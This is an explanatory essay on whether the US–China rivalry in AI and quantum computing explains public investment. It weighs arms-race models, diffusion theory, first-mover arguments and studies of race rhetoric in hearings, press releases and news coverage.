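# The US–China Technology Race in AI and Quantum Computing, and Whether It Explains Government Investment

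## The two technologies, the race framing and the question of cause

Since the late 2010s, politicians, officials and journalists have described the development of artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing as a race between the United States and China. Both governments put public money into both technologies, and in Washington the race is a common argument for this spending. But the rivalry is not necessarily the cause of the spending, because governments have other reasons to want these technologies and some of the programmes are older than the rivalry.

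### What the technologies do and why states want them

AI is software that performs tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as translating, programming or recognising objects in a picture. Present-day systems learn these tasks by training, in which engineers run a program over very large quantities of text, images or other data and adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its output improves. Training takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Economists class AI as a general-purpose technology, which means that, like electricity, it is valuable because it can be used widely across the economy. Governments hope for the growth that such use could bring. Armed forces also want AI. Under Project Maven, which began in 2017, the Pentagon has used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone video.

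A quantum computer works on different physical principles. An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1, while a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of the two. Describing one qubit takes two numbers, and the squares of their magnitudes give the chances of reading a 0 or a 1. Describing *n* entangled qubits, which can't be described separately, takes 2ⁿ numbers, so each extra qubit doubles the total. In *The Quantum Race*, a policy brief from the University of California, Krause (2024) says that 300 reliable qubits could run 2³⁰⁰ computations at the same time, more than there are particles in the visible universe. This overstates what a quantum computer can do, because reading the qubits yields only one result. A quantum program helps only when the programmer can make the wrong answers cancel out and reinforce the right one. Researchers know how to do this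 for some problems, such as simulating molecules and factoring large numbers, but not for most everyday computing. Qubits are also fragile, and correcting their errors is the main engineering obstacle.

Intelligence agencies are interested in quantum computers because of factoring. Much of the encryption that protects bank transfers and government messages is safe only because ordinary computers cannot factor very large numbers in any useful time, and a big enough quantum computer could. Messages sent today are also at risk, because a hostile state can store encrypted traffic now and read it once it has such a machine. Ferrazzini (2025), in *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics*, calls this "harvest now, decrypt later" and cites analysts who expect such machines around 2035. Governments therefore have reason both to build a quantum computer and to replace their current encryption. The replacement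 uses new mathematics and runs on ordinary hardware. President Donald Trump signed an order for each goal on 22 June 2026, and the encryption order set deadlines, according to Defense One's *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing* (2026). Any hostile power with a working machine would pose this threat, so the codebreaking motive does not depend on a contest between two countries.

Quantum sensors measure time and gravity very precisely, and Ferrazzini expects armed forces to use them to track submarines and to navigate where GPS signals fail. Quantum key distribution sends encryption keys in quantum states that an eavesdropper cannot read without disturbing them. China launched the Micius satellite for this kind of communication in 2016. American and British intelligence agencies have doubts about the method, partly because it leaves users vulnerable to attacks by insiders, and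 hackers have already found weak points where the quantum equipment connects to older hardware. Krause judges China ahead in quantum communication and the United States ahead in quantum computing. If so, the two countries are to some extent pursuing different things, which does not fit well with the idea of a single race that one of them will win.

Officials tend to give several reasons at once. In the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), the other order of 22 June, Trump began with innovation, growth, well-paid jobs and national security, then turned to "other nations" that were moving to challenge American leadership. The order does not name China, but it does mention "countries of concern", a phrase American officials commonly apply to China and others. The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Lawmakers Reportedly Pushing Higher Defense Spending on Quantum* (2026)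 was more direct, presenting that summer's push for military quantum funding as an effort to keep pace with China.

### Who pays

In the United States, companies and their investors pay for most AI. Private investment in American AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, while federal AI grants and contracts totaled about $20 billion from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's yearly statistical survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. Private investment in China was one twenty-third of the American figure. The *AI Index Report 2026* warns in its economy chapter that this comparison probably understates Chinese spending, because government guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. These state-backed investment funds are meant to draw in other capital, and they often invest less than their announced size.

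Quantum computing still relies heavily on government funding. The Quantum Economic Development Consortium (QED-C), an industry body, surveyed about a hundred quantum computing companies for its *State of the Global Quantum Industry 2026* (2026). The most common source of funds was government research money, which 52 percent of firms named; 34 percent named venture capital. Firms could name several sources, and the percentages don't measure how much money came from each.

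Private investment in quantum technology has recently grown sharply. McKinsey's *Quantum investment surge* puts investment in quantum start-ups at $12.6 billion in 2025, about six times the 2024 level, with the public share falling from a third to 3 percent. But McKinsey counted only money going into start-ups, which leaves out university research and government laboratories. QED-C's *Global Quantum Computing Market to Double by 2028* (2026) estimates that, worldwide, governments added more than $12.7 billion to their quantum commitments during 2025, while venture capitalists invested $4.9 billion. Even these figures are only loosely comparable, because commitments can take many years to turn into spending. The safest reading is that public money is still the main source of research funding but no longer dominates the financing of the companies.

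This difference affects what public spending can show about a government's motives. A government that wants its country to lead in AI can let companies fund most of the work, so modest public spending on AI does not prove that officials care little about China. Quantum computing earns little revenue so far, so governments that wanted it have usually had to pay for its development. The standard economic argument for doing so is that investors avoid research so far from profit. That argument weakened in 2025, but in May 2026 the Trump administration still announced more than $2 billion of direct federal investment in the quantum industry. The investment probably had some cause besides a shortage of private capital, but that cause could as easily be lobbying or hopes for jobs as rivalry with China.

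### The vocabulary of the race

Race framing means describing technology development as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win. A framing can be accurate, but it is still one of several possible descriptions, and the choice among them can affect what voters and legislators will support.

Writers use three related expressions as if they meant the same, and they point to different kinds of spending:

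- In an *arms race*, two states build up military strength, each in answer to the other. If AI or quantum computing is an arms race, defence budgets should follow the rival's capabilities.
- An *innovation race* is a contest to invent or commercialise something first. Krause uses the phrase, and the prizes he has in mind are largely commercial, such as an early customer base and influence over technical standards. It argues for research money and industrial subsidies.
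- *Strategic competition* has no finishing line. It covers a long rivalry over power and influence in which states also use trade rules, alliances and diplomacy, and it can justify spending on almost anything, which makes it hard to test.

Three scholarly terms describe the politics behind such language. One is *technopolitics*, whose best-known definition comes from the historian Gabrielle Hecht's *The Radiance of France* (1998), a study of French nuclear power after the Second World War. Hecht used it to mean the strategic practice of designing or using technology to pursue political goals. For example, French engineers built ideas about the nation into their choice of reactor. Scholars now also use the word for the study of how politics and technical choices shape each other. Writers on quantum computing often use it more loosely. *Framework for understanding quantum computing use cases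 from a multidisciplinary perspective* (Ukpabi, Karjaluoto and colleagues, 2022) ties it to the claim that technological leadership is central to world domination, which is closer to race framing than to Hecht's idea.

*Techno-nationalism* is the view that a nation's security and standing depend on its own technological strength. Robert Reich, later US labour secretary, popularised the word in 1987, when Americans were worried about Japan as a rival. A techno-nationalist need not believe in a race, since a government can want its own chip industry without caring who comes first.

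*Securitisation* means presenting an issue as a threat to national survival so that unusual measures seem justified. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars of the Copenhagen School developed the idea in the 1990s. The theory focuses on persuasion, because an audience has to accept the speaker's claim. Ukpabi and colleagues summarise one application of the theory to quantum technology, which took the codebreaking danger seriously but held that most of the security worries were a natural response to an unfamiliar technology.

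### What counts as government investment, and the main dates

Government investment here means public money for a technology. The oldest forms are research grants and procurement, in which a government buys equipment or services for its own use. Governments also pay subsidies, take equity stakes in companies and set up state-backed funds. In his June order, Trump added prizes and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product that does not exist yet), both of which reward results. Export controls and regulation are not investment, although the same arguments about China support them.

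American figures need particular care because Congress authorises spending up to a set sum, then provides the money through a separate appropriation. The National Quantum Initiative Act, the main American quantum law, expired in 2023, and Congress had not renewed it by June 2026, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). Funding continued anyway. OODA Loop's *National Quantum Initiative* reports over $1 billion for federal quantum research in fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Trump's order provided no money, and its instructions apply only if Congress appropriates funds.

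Accounts of the race usually start with Made in China 2025, a plan that China's State Council issued in May 2015 to upgrade ten priority industries and rely less on foreign technology. The plan drew on a German programme for automated manufacturing and set a target of 70 percent domestic content in core components and materials by 2025. It does not name AI or quantum computing among the ten industries; the closest is next-generation information technology. The plan can be read as a middle-income country's attempt to move beyond cheap manufacturing, or as a bid to displace American firms. American officials took the second view when they justified tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018.

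- **May 2015:** China issues Made in China 2025.
- **July 2017:** China's State Council adopts a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.
- **December 2018:** Trump signs the National Quantum Initiative Act.
- **August–October 2022:** Congress subsidises chip factories through the CHIPS and Science Act, and the Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips to China.
- **July 2025:** The White House publishes America's AI Action Plan under the main title "Winning the Race".
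- **November 2025:** Trump launches the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI.
- **January 2026:** Senators of both parties introduce *A Bill To reauthorize the National Quantum Initiative Act* (2026).
- **Early 2026:** China adopts its 15th Five-Year Plan, with quantum technology ranked first among future industries, ahead of AI, as Fortune (2026) reports.
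- **May–June 2026:** The Trump administration announces its quantum investments, and the two quantum orders follow.
- **Late 2026:** The House is due to consider a 68 percent rise in military quantum spending, to $567 million, by The Quantum Insider's August account.

### Three claims about cause

Race talk and public money appear together often enough in these dates to suggest a connection. Three competing claims could explain it. The *rivalry claim* is that Chinese progress, or the fear of it, makes American officials spend, and vice versa. The *approval claim* is that officials want the money for other reasons, such as jobs, science or a laboratory in their home state, and the race framing wins them the votes. The *label claim* is that the spending would have happened anyway, and officials merely describe it in the language of the day. The claims have different implications for spending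 if the rivalry changed but the talk did not, or the reverse.

| Claim | Race talk stops, but officials still fear Chinese progress | Chinese progress stalls, but race talk goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Spending holds | Spending falls |
| Approval | Spending falls for lack of votes | Spending holds while the talk persuades |
| Label | Spending holds | Spending holds |

Either experiment is rarely available in practice. Observers usually see spending and talk of a race rise over the same years, which all three claims predict. Chinese progress could have led to both the talk and the spending, the talk could have led to the spending, or the spending could have been coming for other reasons and the talk became attached to it. Timing is limited evidence, because speeches that come before a budget increase may have helped bring it about, or the speakers may have known it was coming. Each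 claim can also be true of a different part of the same budget.

Statements about the race tend to blur the distinction between the rivalry claim and the approval claim. Axios, a news site, reported during the first Trump administration that politicising AI and quantum computing had led to "a rush of investment", which fits either. In the same article, Tarun Chhabra of Georgetown University argued that a drive for geopolitical dominance lay behind the Chinese Communist Party's whole view of technology, which is the rivalry claim, though he also named social control at home as a motive. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a former Pentagon strategist, thought the "political drumbeat" could help build a national consensus on the importance of AI, which is close to the approval claim.

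The age of the programmes supports the label claim. Doug Finke, who writes for the Quantum Computing Report, dates American government funding of quantum technology to 1994, the year the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could factor large numbers and long before anyone spoke of a quantum race with China. But rivalry could still explain later increases in funding, so the label claim needs evidence about those increases as well as the starting date. The regional volume of QED-C's *State of the Global Quantum Industry 2026* shows that Canada, Germany, India and other countries also have national quantum programmes. Defenders of the label claim can argue that these countries are investing without any prospect of winning a contest between the US and China. Supporters of the rivalry claim can reply that these governments are reacting to the same contest, because they fear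 depending on either power.

Government funding also does not always rise when officials talk of a race. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates American federal research, gave "U.S. global dominance in AI" as an aim of that research in its *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The president requested $2.8 billion for AI research in 2026, down from an estimated $4.2 billion in 2025, though Congress sets the final sum. The council described federal research as a complement to industry's existing work, so the officials involved may have believed in the race but expected companies to compete in it.

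## Theories of why rivalry would, or would not, raise public spending on technology

To claim that rivalry raises public spending, one must explain why progress in one country would make the other's government spend more. The best-known mathematical explanation is the arms-race model of the British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, which reached a wide readership in 1960 through his posthumous book *Arms and Insecurity*. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) reviews later research on the model.

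### Richardson's arms-race model

Richardson supposed that a state's arms spending, x, changes over time at the rate

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here y is the rival's spending, k measures how strongly the state reacts to it, and a measures fatigue, or how strongly the cost of existing spending holds the state back. Richardson called g "grievance", but mathematically it covers every motive that does not depend on the rival's budget. For AI or quantum computing, g would include hopes for growth, pressure from universities and the wish for local jobs. The rival has a matching equation with its own coefficients.

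Suppose the two states are alike, so that x and y are equal. Spending stops changing when kx − ax + g = 0, which gives x = g/(a − k). Let g be 1 and a be 0.5. If the states ignore each other, k is 0 and each settles at a spending level of 2. If k is 0.25, each settles at 4. Rivalry has doubled both budgets, although neither state has any new reason of its own to spend. At k = 0.4 the level is 10, and once k reaches a, spending grows without limit. Richardson thought this growth could end in war, and Smith adds that in principle it could end in bankruptcy.

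An observer who sees only a budget of 4 cannot tell whether rivalry produced it, because two states that ignore each other but have stronger motives of their own, with g at 2, also settle at 4. Rising budgets do not settle the question either. If a scientific breakthrough made quantum computers look more useful, g and spending would rise in both countries without either reacting to the other. Smith makes the same point about military budgets, which can grow exponentially because of a military-industrial complex inside each country, or because both countries are responding to a third. Richardson took the exponential growth in the spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914 as support for his model, but these other causes could also explain it.

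The two cases lead to different spending when the rival changes its own. If the rival cuts its spending from 4 to 3 and keeps it there, spending by a state with k = 0.25 and g = 1 gradually falls to 3.5, while spending by a state with k = 0 and g = 2 stays at 4. Rivals seldom make such cuts, so researchers instead look at the order of events, such as whether one country's subsidies tend to follow another's.

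Tests of this sort on military budgets have mostly failed to support the model. In *Arms Race Modeling*, Majeski and Jones (1981) checked whether the two sides' spending was statistically connected in twelve pairs of countries or blocs that researchers commonly treated as arms races. In most pairs it was not, and where it was, Richardson's equations did not describe the connection well. Smith reports that most later surveys found little evidence of a stable relationship. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

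These failures don't prove that rivalry has no effect, because a test can also fail when the researcher picks the wrong measure or time lag. Choosing a measure is especially hard for AI. American officials may react to Chinese models and chips much more than to Beijing's budget, and much of the American response may be private spending. The x and y in the equations can also be different kinds of things. Smith gives the example of the contest between castle design and siege equipment, and codebreaking computers and new encryption are a similar pair.

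Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, modelled a race to develop a new weapon, which is closer to the present case. In this model, the leader outspends the laggard, and both work harder as the gap between them narrows. A Chinese breakthrough could then raise American spending even if the Chinese budget stayed the same, whereas in Richardson's model only the rival's spending matters.

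### Why a state might react, and why it might not

Richardson did not explain why k should be above zero. He described his equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The usual explanation is the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. One state arms to protect itself, and its neighbour, unsure whether the weapons are only for defence, arms in turn. Both end up poorer and no safer. Game theorists often present this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states would be better off if neither armed, but each does better by arming, whatever the other does.

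The strength of the reaction depends partly on whether the technology favours attack. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, uses a formal model to show that, as long as peace holds, a growing advantage for the attacker forces states to spend more of their resources on arms to deter each other. Quantum technology can serve defence or attack. New encryption protects the state that adopts it without threatening anyone else's communications, so it gives a rival little reason to respond with similar spending. But a large quantum computer built to simulate molecules could also break codes, and a foreign government cannot easily tell which use its owner intends. The security dilemma should therefore drive spending on quantum computers more than spending on new encryption.

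But states do not always respond to danger. Taliaferro (2006) argues in *State building for future wars* that external vulnerability gives a state reason to copy the leading powers or counter them through innovation, but that whether it does so also depends on its ability to draw resources from its own society.

Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, argues that governments face opposition at home when they back innovation. New technology redistributes wealth and power, and in a passage that Georgia Tech quotes, he writes that "the losers resort to politics to slow innovation". His theory of "creative insecurity", from *The Politics of Innovation* (2016), is that governments accept this opposition when threats from abroad outweigh tensions at home. The threat can be military, in which case the state wants to be able to make its own weapons, or economic, as when a country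 needs exports to pay for imported food and energy.

*Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?* (Taylor, 2018), a talk based on his book, lists the signs Taylor uses to judge the balance between domestic tension and external threat. He counts frequent strikes, high inequality and a recent civil war as signs of domestic tension. His signs of external threat are a long recent history of conflict with other states and heavy dependence on imported food and energy. Taylor found that countries facing more external threat between 1975 and 1995 tended to innovate more, but none of the correlations was above 0.35, so other factors explain much of the variation. He classes Finland, Israel, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan as rapid innovators, and several of them have had dangerous neighbours.

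Taylor measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, not by government budgets. A threatened country might produce more patents because its government spent more, or because its engineers trained abroad, which he considers important. His theory also gives no clear forecast for the United States. China is a serious external rival, but the United States has high inequality and produces most of its own food and energy, and Taylor weighs both against the external threat. If he is right, alarm about China will be least effective when Americans are most divided over who gains from AI.

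### Explanations that need no rival

The standard economic argument for public research spending does not depend on rivalry with China. Companies do less basic research than would benefit society because profits take a long time to come and because they can't easily stop competitors from using what they learn. On this theory, public funding should go mainly to work that private investors avoid, and it should shrink as they start to fund that work.

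Market failure explains why public spending might be useful, but not why a government spends. Taylor makes this objection to theories that attribute innovation to good institutions. He lists 20 countries that have had strong democratic government for at least thirty years without becoming top innovators, including Italy, India and Costa Rica. Many governments face the same market failures, but some do much more to correct them, and that difference needs a political explanation.

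Interest-group politics is one possible explanation for public spending on technology. A subsidy gives a great deal to a few companies, laboratories or districts and costs each taxpayer very little, so the beneficiaries have far more reason to organise. Smith cites Dieter Senghaas, a peace researcher who thought the action-reaction account of arms races "highly dubious, if not completely false" and traced weapons programmes to the internal demands of each country's armaments policy. In Richardson's equation, these internal demands are a large g. Organised interests can also oppose new technology, as Taylor's losers do, so the theory predicts that spending will favour influential groups, but not that total spending will always rise.

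Securitisation is harder to classify, because it involves a rival but does not require the rival to have done much. It requires only that officials persuade their audience of a threat, as happened after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. In Richardson's terms, persuasion changes k, or what the audience believes about y, but not y itself. The theory is compatible with a real threat, so proof that China is strong in AI would not refute it. Cases where alarm rose but Chinese capabilities did not, or the reverse, would test it better.

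### Whether the race has a finish line

Other critics accept that the two countries compete but reject the description of that competition as a race. Contributors to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, object that the metaphor implies a finish line, which competition in AI lacks. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, makes the same objection to the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025, which it compares to Washington's approach to the space race. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, also in Foreign Affairs, argues that governments and companies are spending heavily without a clear idea of what winning would look like.

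This criticism counts more against the image of a sprint with one winner than against the claim that rivalry raises spending. Arms races have never had finish lines either, as Smith observes, and Richardson's equations contain none. Two governments can drive up each other's spending for decades even if neither can win.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that national power comes from diffusion, the spread of a general-purpose technology through the whole economy. In his account, the country that spreads the technology fastest gains most, even if someone else invented it. He rejects the "leading sector" view, in which a country rises by dominating the most advanced new industries. Diffusion requires what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning education and training that give large numbers of ordinary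 engineers a working knowledge of the technology.

Ding's evidence is mainly historical. In Britain's industrial revolution, mechanics' institutes spread engineering knowledge through evening lectures. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the more advanced chemical industry, but the United States spread machine tools across its factories and overtook it in productivity. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American businesses used computers more widely, and Japan never overtook the United States. He thinks the United States is also better placed than China to spread AI.

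*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's theory and his reply. Daniel Drezner points out that a general-purpose technology is easier to recognise afterwards than in advance. Ding replies that researchers have begun to identify such technologies early, for instance by counting how many fields of patents use their vocabulary. David Kang doubts that the Japanese case proves much, because Japan had a far smaller population than the United States. China has about four times the American population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size. By his figures, Japan's total output reached 71 percent of the American level in the early 1990s, and China's is now around 65 percent.

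Drezner's other objection, that diffusion can take decades and few politicians plan that far ahead, bears more directly on public spending. Ding concedes a related problem: policies for diffusion benefit many people a little, while policies for a leading sector benefit a smaller group. Companies at the frontier therefore have more reason to lobby than the future students of a technical college. Ding could be right about what makes countries powerful, and his theory could still be a poor guide to what governments fund. A government that accepted his theory might care just as much about China, but it would spend its money on training and adoption and worry less about who released the best model this year.

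RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* takes roughly that position. It describes a belief in national security circles that the contest is a sprint to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. It proposes that the United States prepare instead for an "AI diffusion marathon".

### The case for coming first

Defenders of the sprint can answer that some capabilities have a threshold, most clearly codebreaking. A quantum computer slightly too small to break common encryption breaks none of it. The first state to cross the threshold could read messages it had already intercepted and, if it kept the machine secret, keep reading new ones until its targets changed their encryption. Its advantage would still be limited, because a rival that finished a year later could decrypt its own stockpile, and every message sent with the new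 encryption would shrink the advantage further, provided that encryption held. But a year of reading another government's secrets might be worth a great deal in a crisis, and the later spread of the technology would not undo that benefit.

For AI, the argument depends on AGI, a system that could do the full range of cognitive work, including AI research. A country that had AGI first might use it to build a better system, and its lead would grow. Richardson's model cannot represent this. According to Smith, the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued that military technologies with increasing returns, where each further investment yields more than the last, make the dominant state more dominant and push weaker states towards other kinds of weapon. If AI works like that, a small difference in timing could have very large effects, and spending early would make sense even at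 great cost.

Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, says Washington's strategy rests partly on the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will gain a permanent advantage, and questions that belief. The disagreement is over whether a leader's advantage would compound faster than a rival could copy, steal or independently reproduce its work. The record so far gives the sceptics some support. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with the best American ones, despite American restrictions on the chips it could buy. Defenders of the strategy can reply that no earlier model did enough AI research itself to make a lead compound. Whether or not the argument is right, it can explain budgets if officials believe it.

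In *Winning the Defining Contest* (2025), Brandon Kirk Williams argues for treating AI as a contest between peers. Williams, who wrote the article while at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls China a "peer competitor", though he also writes that it is unclear how soon China will reach peer status. He expects the countries that move first to gain in economic growth, robotics, biotechnology and military deterrence, and he presents the pursuit of AGI as the most fiercely contested part of the rivalry.

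Williams wants both to come first and to spread the technology. He cites Ding, compares AI to electricity and says that the country that diffuses it successfully will gain a decisive edge. He is cautious about public money, and wants Washington to spend it wisely and encourage private capital. Much of his advice concerns export controls, limits on American investment in China, lighter regulation and faster use of AI in government. So a writer can believe strongly in the race and still recommend policies that add little to a research budget.

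### What the theories predict

Several of these theories could be true of the same programme. They differ most in what they predict about when money arrives, what it buys and how governments outside the rivalry behave. Comparisons with those governments need care because they may still be reacting to the rivalry. Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, warn against studying two countries without their wider strategic setting. In the table, the rows on diffusion and first-mover advantage describe what governments would do if they accepted those arguments.

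| Theory | Timing | Targets | Countries outside the rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race and security dilemma | Spending follows the rival's, down as well as up | Military uses, especially those that favour attack | React only if one of the two threatens them |
| Creative insecurity | Rises when foreign threats outweigh domestic tensions | Weapons, exports and substitutes for imports | Exposed states invest heavily because of their own threats |
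| Market failure | Falls as private investors arrive | Basic research | Invest for the same reasons |
| Interest groups | Follows lobbying and elections | Companies, laboratories and districts with influence | Depends on their own industries |
| Securitisation | Rises after successful alarm, whatever the rival's real progress | Whatever officials have tied to national survival | Rises where leaders persuade their own audiences |
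| Diffusion | Steady over decades | Training and adoption | Can gain without inventing the technology |
| First-mover advantage | Surges when rivals are close or a threshold seems near | Frontier AI and codebreaking machines | Those far behind have little reason to join the sprint |

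## How the race is described, and whether the description persuades the public

Describing the rivalry as a race can increase public funding only if it changes what someone is willing to fund. Under the approval claim, that person is a voter or legislator who would otherwise refuse the money. Securitisation theory also requires an audience that accepts the threat. Researchers have studied the language used in official documents, hearings, news articles and press releases, and pollsters have asked Americans whether they agree with it. Some experiments also test whether mentioning the rivalry changes people's answers.

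### The wording of American policy

Few official documents describe the race as plainly as the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It opens with a statement by Trump that "our global competitors race to exploit these technologies" and that American technological dominance must therefore be "unquestioned and unchallenged". The introduction begins by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Asia Times quotes the next lines, in which the administration predicts that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, and compares the contest to the space race. The plan's official website also lists "a new era of human flourishing" among the promised rewards.

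This wording mixes several kinds of contest, including an arms race for military benefits and an innovation race over global standards. The plan measures success by the size of an ecosystem, meaning the companies, users and infrastructure around a technology, so the contest has no single end point comparable to the Moon landing. The plan names China only after the opening passages, for instance in a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

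Much of what the plan recommends would also cost the Treasury little. The plan contains more than 90 federal actions on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy, and the first group is about cutting regulation.

The quantum documents use milder language. The first Trump administration promised a "science-first" approach in its *National Strategic Overview for Quantum Information Science* (2018) and listed international cooperation among its aims. The research order of June 2026 does not name China. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, welcomed the order as a commitment to "securing American leadership".

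Leadership implies that other countries are behind, but not that there is a finish line or a single opponent. The trade press has named China more readily, so someone who read only press coverage could conclude that American quantum policy is more focused on China than the official documents suggest.

### How common the framing is

It is hard to establish whether this language has become more common. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) cites a count by Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding, who reported fewer than 300 Google results for "AI arms race" before 2016 and more than 50,000 by 2018. But people were also writing more about AI in general in those years, so the increase alone doesn't show that a larger share of that writing used the phrase.

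*Mainframes* (2020), a study by Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 4,000 English-language articles published over seven years. The number of articles that described AI as a competition rose, but their share of all articles about AI fell because AI coverage as a whole grew faster. *Contending Frames* (2021), a CSET follow-up, compared the competition frame with three others: killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Both studies came out before ChatGPT, the American chip controls of 2022 and DeepSeek, but they show that the race was one of several stories about AI that people could have used to argue for public money.

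Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach marked passages of one to six lines that expressed an understanding of AI and grouped them into themes. Three themes recurred: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and what Leach calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that the country needs and that promotes its values.

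Several of Leach's examples of AI nationalism concern China or the American lead. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators to weigh security risks against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, head of the AI company Deep Media, warned them not to copy China's state-driven regulation. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, said China wanted its AI to reinforce Communist Party values, and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthens open markets and democracy.

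These speakers were arguing about rules, which the subcommittee had met to discuss, and none was asking for money. The hearings are therefore good evidence that people use the rivalry with China to argue for light regulation, but poor evidence about budgets. Leach also gives examples but no frequencies, so a reader cannot tell whether AI nationalism took up ten minutes of the 15 hours or several hours. The category is also broad enough to include a plea by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that new laws should not hold back small companies, and a senator's remark that AI is a form of expression. Neither mentions a rival.

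Leach argues more broadly that industry witnesses supplied these ideas and senators took them up. The order of the hearings does not support this for the remarks about China, because Coons spoke at the first hearing, before Dally testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth. Coons may have heard the argument from companies on other occasions, but many politicians had been worrying about Chinese technology for years. It is also unclear how many of the witnesses represented industry. Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but an appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight classed simply as technology industry and five more with past or partial ties to it.

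One example in Leach's paper does concern public money, but the argument for spending it was about access to research rather than competition with China. In March 2020 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended that the government pay for a national AI research infrastructure. Leach cites the researcher Meredith Whittaker, who pointed out that the commission presented this as "democratizing" access to AI research. The commission made this argument even though it was preoccupied with China. A year later, in a passage that McInerney quotes, it wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition" with China.

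Publicity for quantum technology shows a similar range of arguments. *Can Quantum Physics Help Fight Climate Change?* (Bernstein, Krajewski and Fisher, 2025) analysed 100 of the 305 press releases found in a news database for the first five months of 2024. The study labelled passages in the releases and sorted more than 8,500 labels into ten themes, one of which was geopolitics and sovereignty. In one release, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences claimed that only China had achieved quantum superiority, although Google had announced such a result in 2019. Another described Canadian plans to monitor the Arctic with quantum sensors, which Canada might want regardless of the US–China rivalry.

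Bernstein and colleagues searched for releases that mentioned climate change, so their sample cannot show how often quantum publicity refers to a race. In some of these releases, officials justified public money on other grounds. State leaders in Colorado promoted a tax credit for quantum companies and universities with a forecast of 10,000 jobs. The Canadian government presented more than $11 million for quantum organisations in British Columbia as support for growth and innovation. These cases fit the label claim because they show that officials can argue for quantum spending without mentioning China, but they don't show that the race would have been a weaker argument.

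### Criticism of the language, and the replies

McInerney objects that American writing about the AI race is often hostile to Chinese people as well as to the Chinese state. In 2022 and 2023 McInerney set up daily Google alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race" and "China US tech competition" and picked out relevant articles, mainly from American media. Some writers and officials in these articles treat the contest as a clash between civilisations. One journalist traced China's advantage in collecting data to Confucius, and an American general argued that the United States had a moral compass because it was a "Judeo-Christian society". McInerney connects such remarks to the "Yellow Peril", an old Western fear of domination by Asia, and to the American panic over Japanese industry in the 1980s.

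McInerney adds that this way of talking treats people of Chinese descent in the United States as agents of Beijing. The main example is the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. MIT Technology Review found that 88 percent of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage. The programme covered much more than AI, so talk of an AI race can have been at most part of its background. McInerney searched for articles that used the language of arms races and competition, so the study illustrates the hostile versions but doesn't show how typical they are.

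The comparison with Japan is most relevant to public spending. Americans wrote about Japan's technology as a threat to their country even though Japan was a democracy and a military ally. If commercial success alone can cause such alarm, alarm about China does not prove that officials are responding to a military danger.

Other critics focus on who benefits. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that the arms-race framing helps those companies justify their expansion and deflect calls for restraint. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) quotes Shyam Sankar, technology chief of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon. Sankar told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China" and in an AI arms race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how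 Mark Zuckerberg used Chinese competition in 2018 to warn senators against restricting facial recognition. A speaker's financial interest is a reason to check the claim, but it does not make the claim false.

Scholars of quantum technology have also warned that talk of a race could create one. Coenen, Grinbaum and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Quantum Technologies and Society* that stories about gold rushes and arms races "not only describe but also prescribe" what comes next. Suppose American officials call quantum computing a race, then restrict scientific exchange and move research into military laboratories. Chinese officials respond by doing the same, and the Americans take this as proof that they were right. In Richardson's model, this amounts to a rise in k, the strength of each side's reaction, without any prior change in either side's capabilities.

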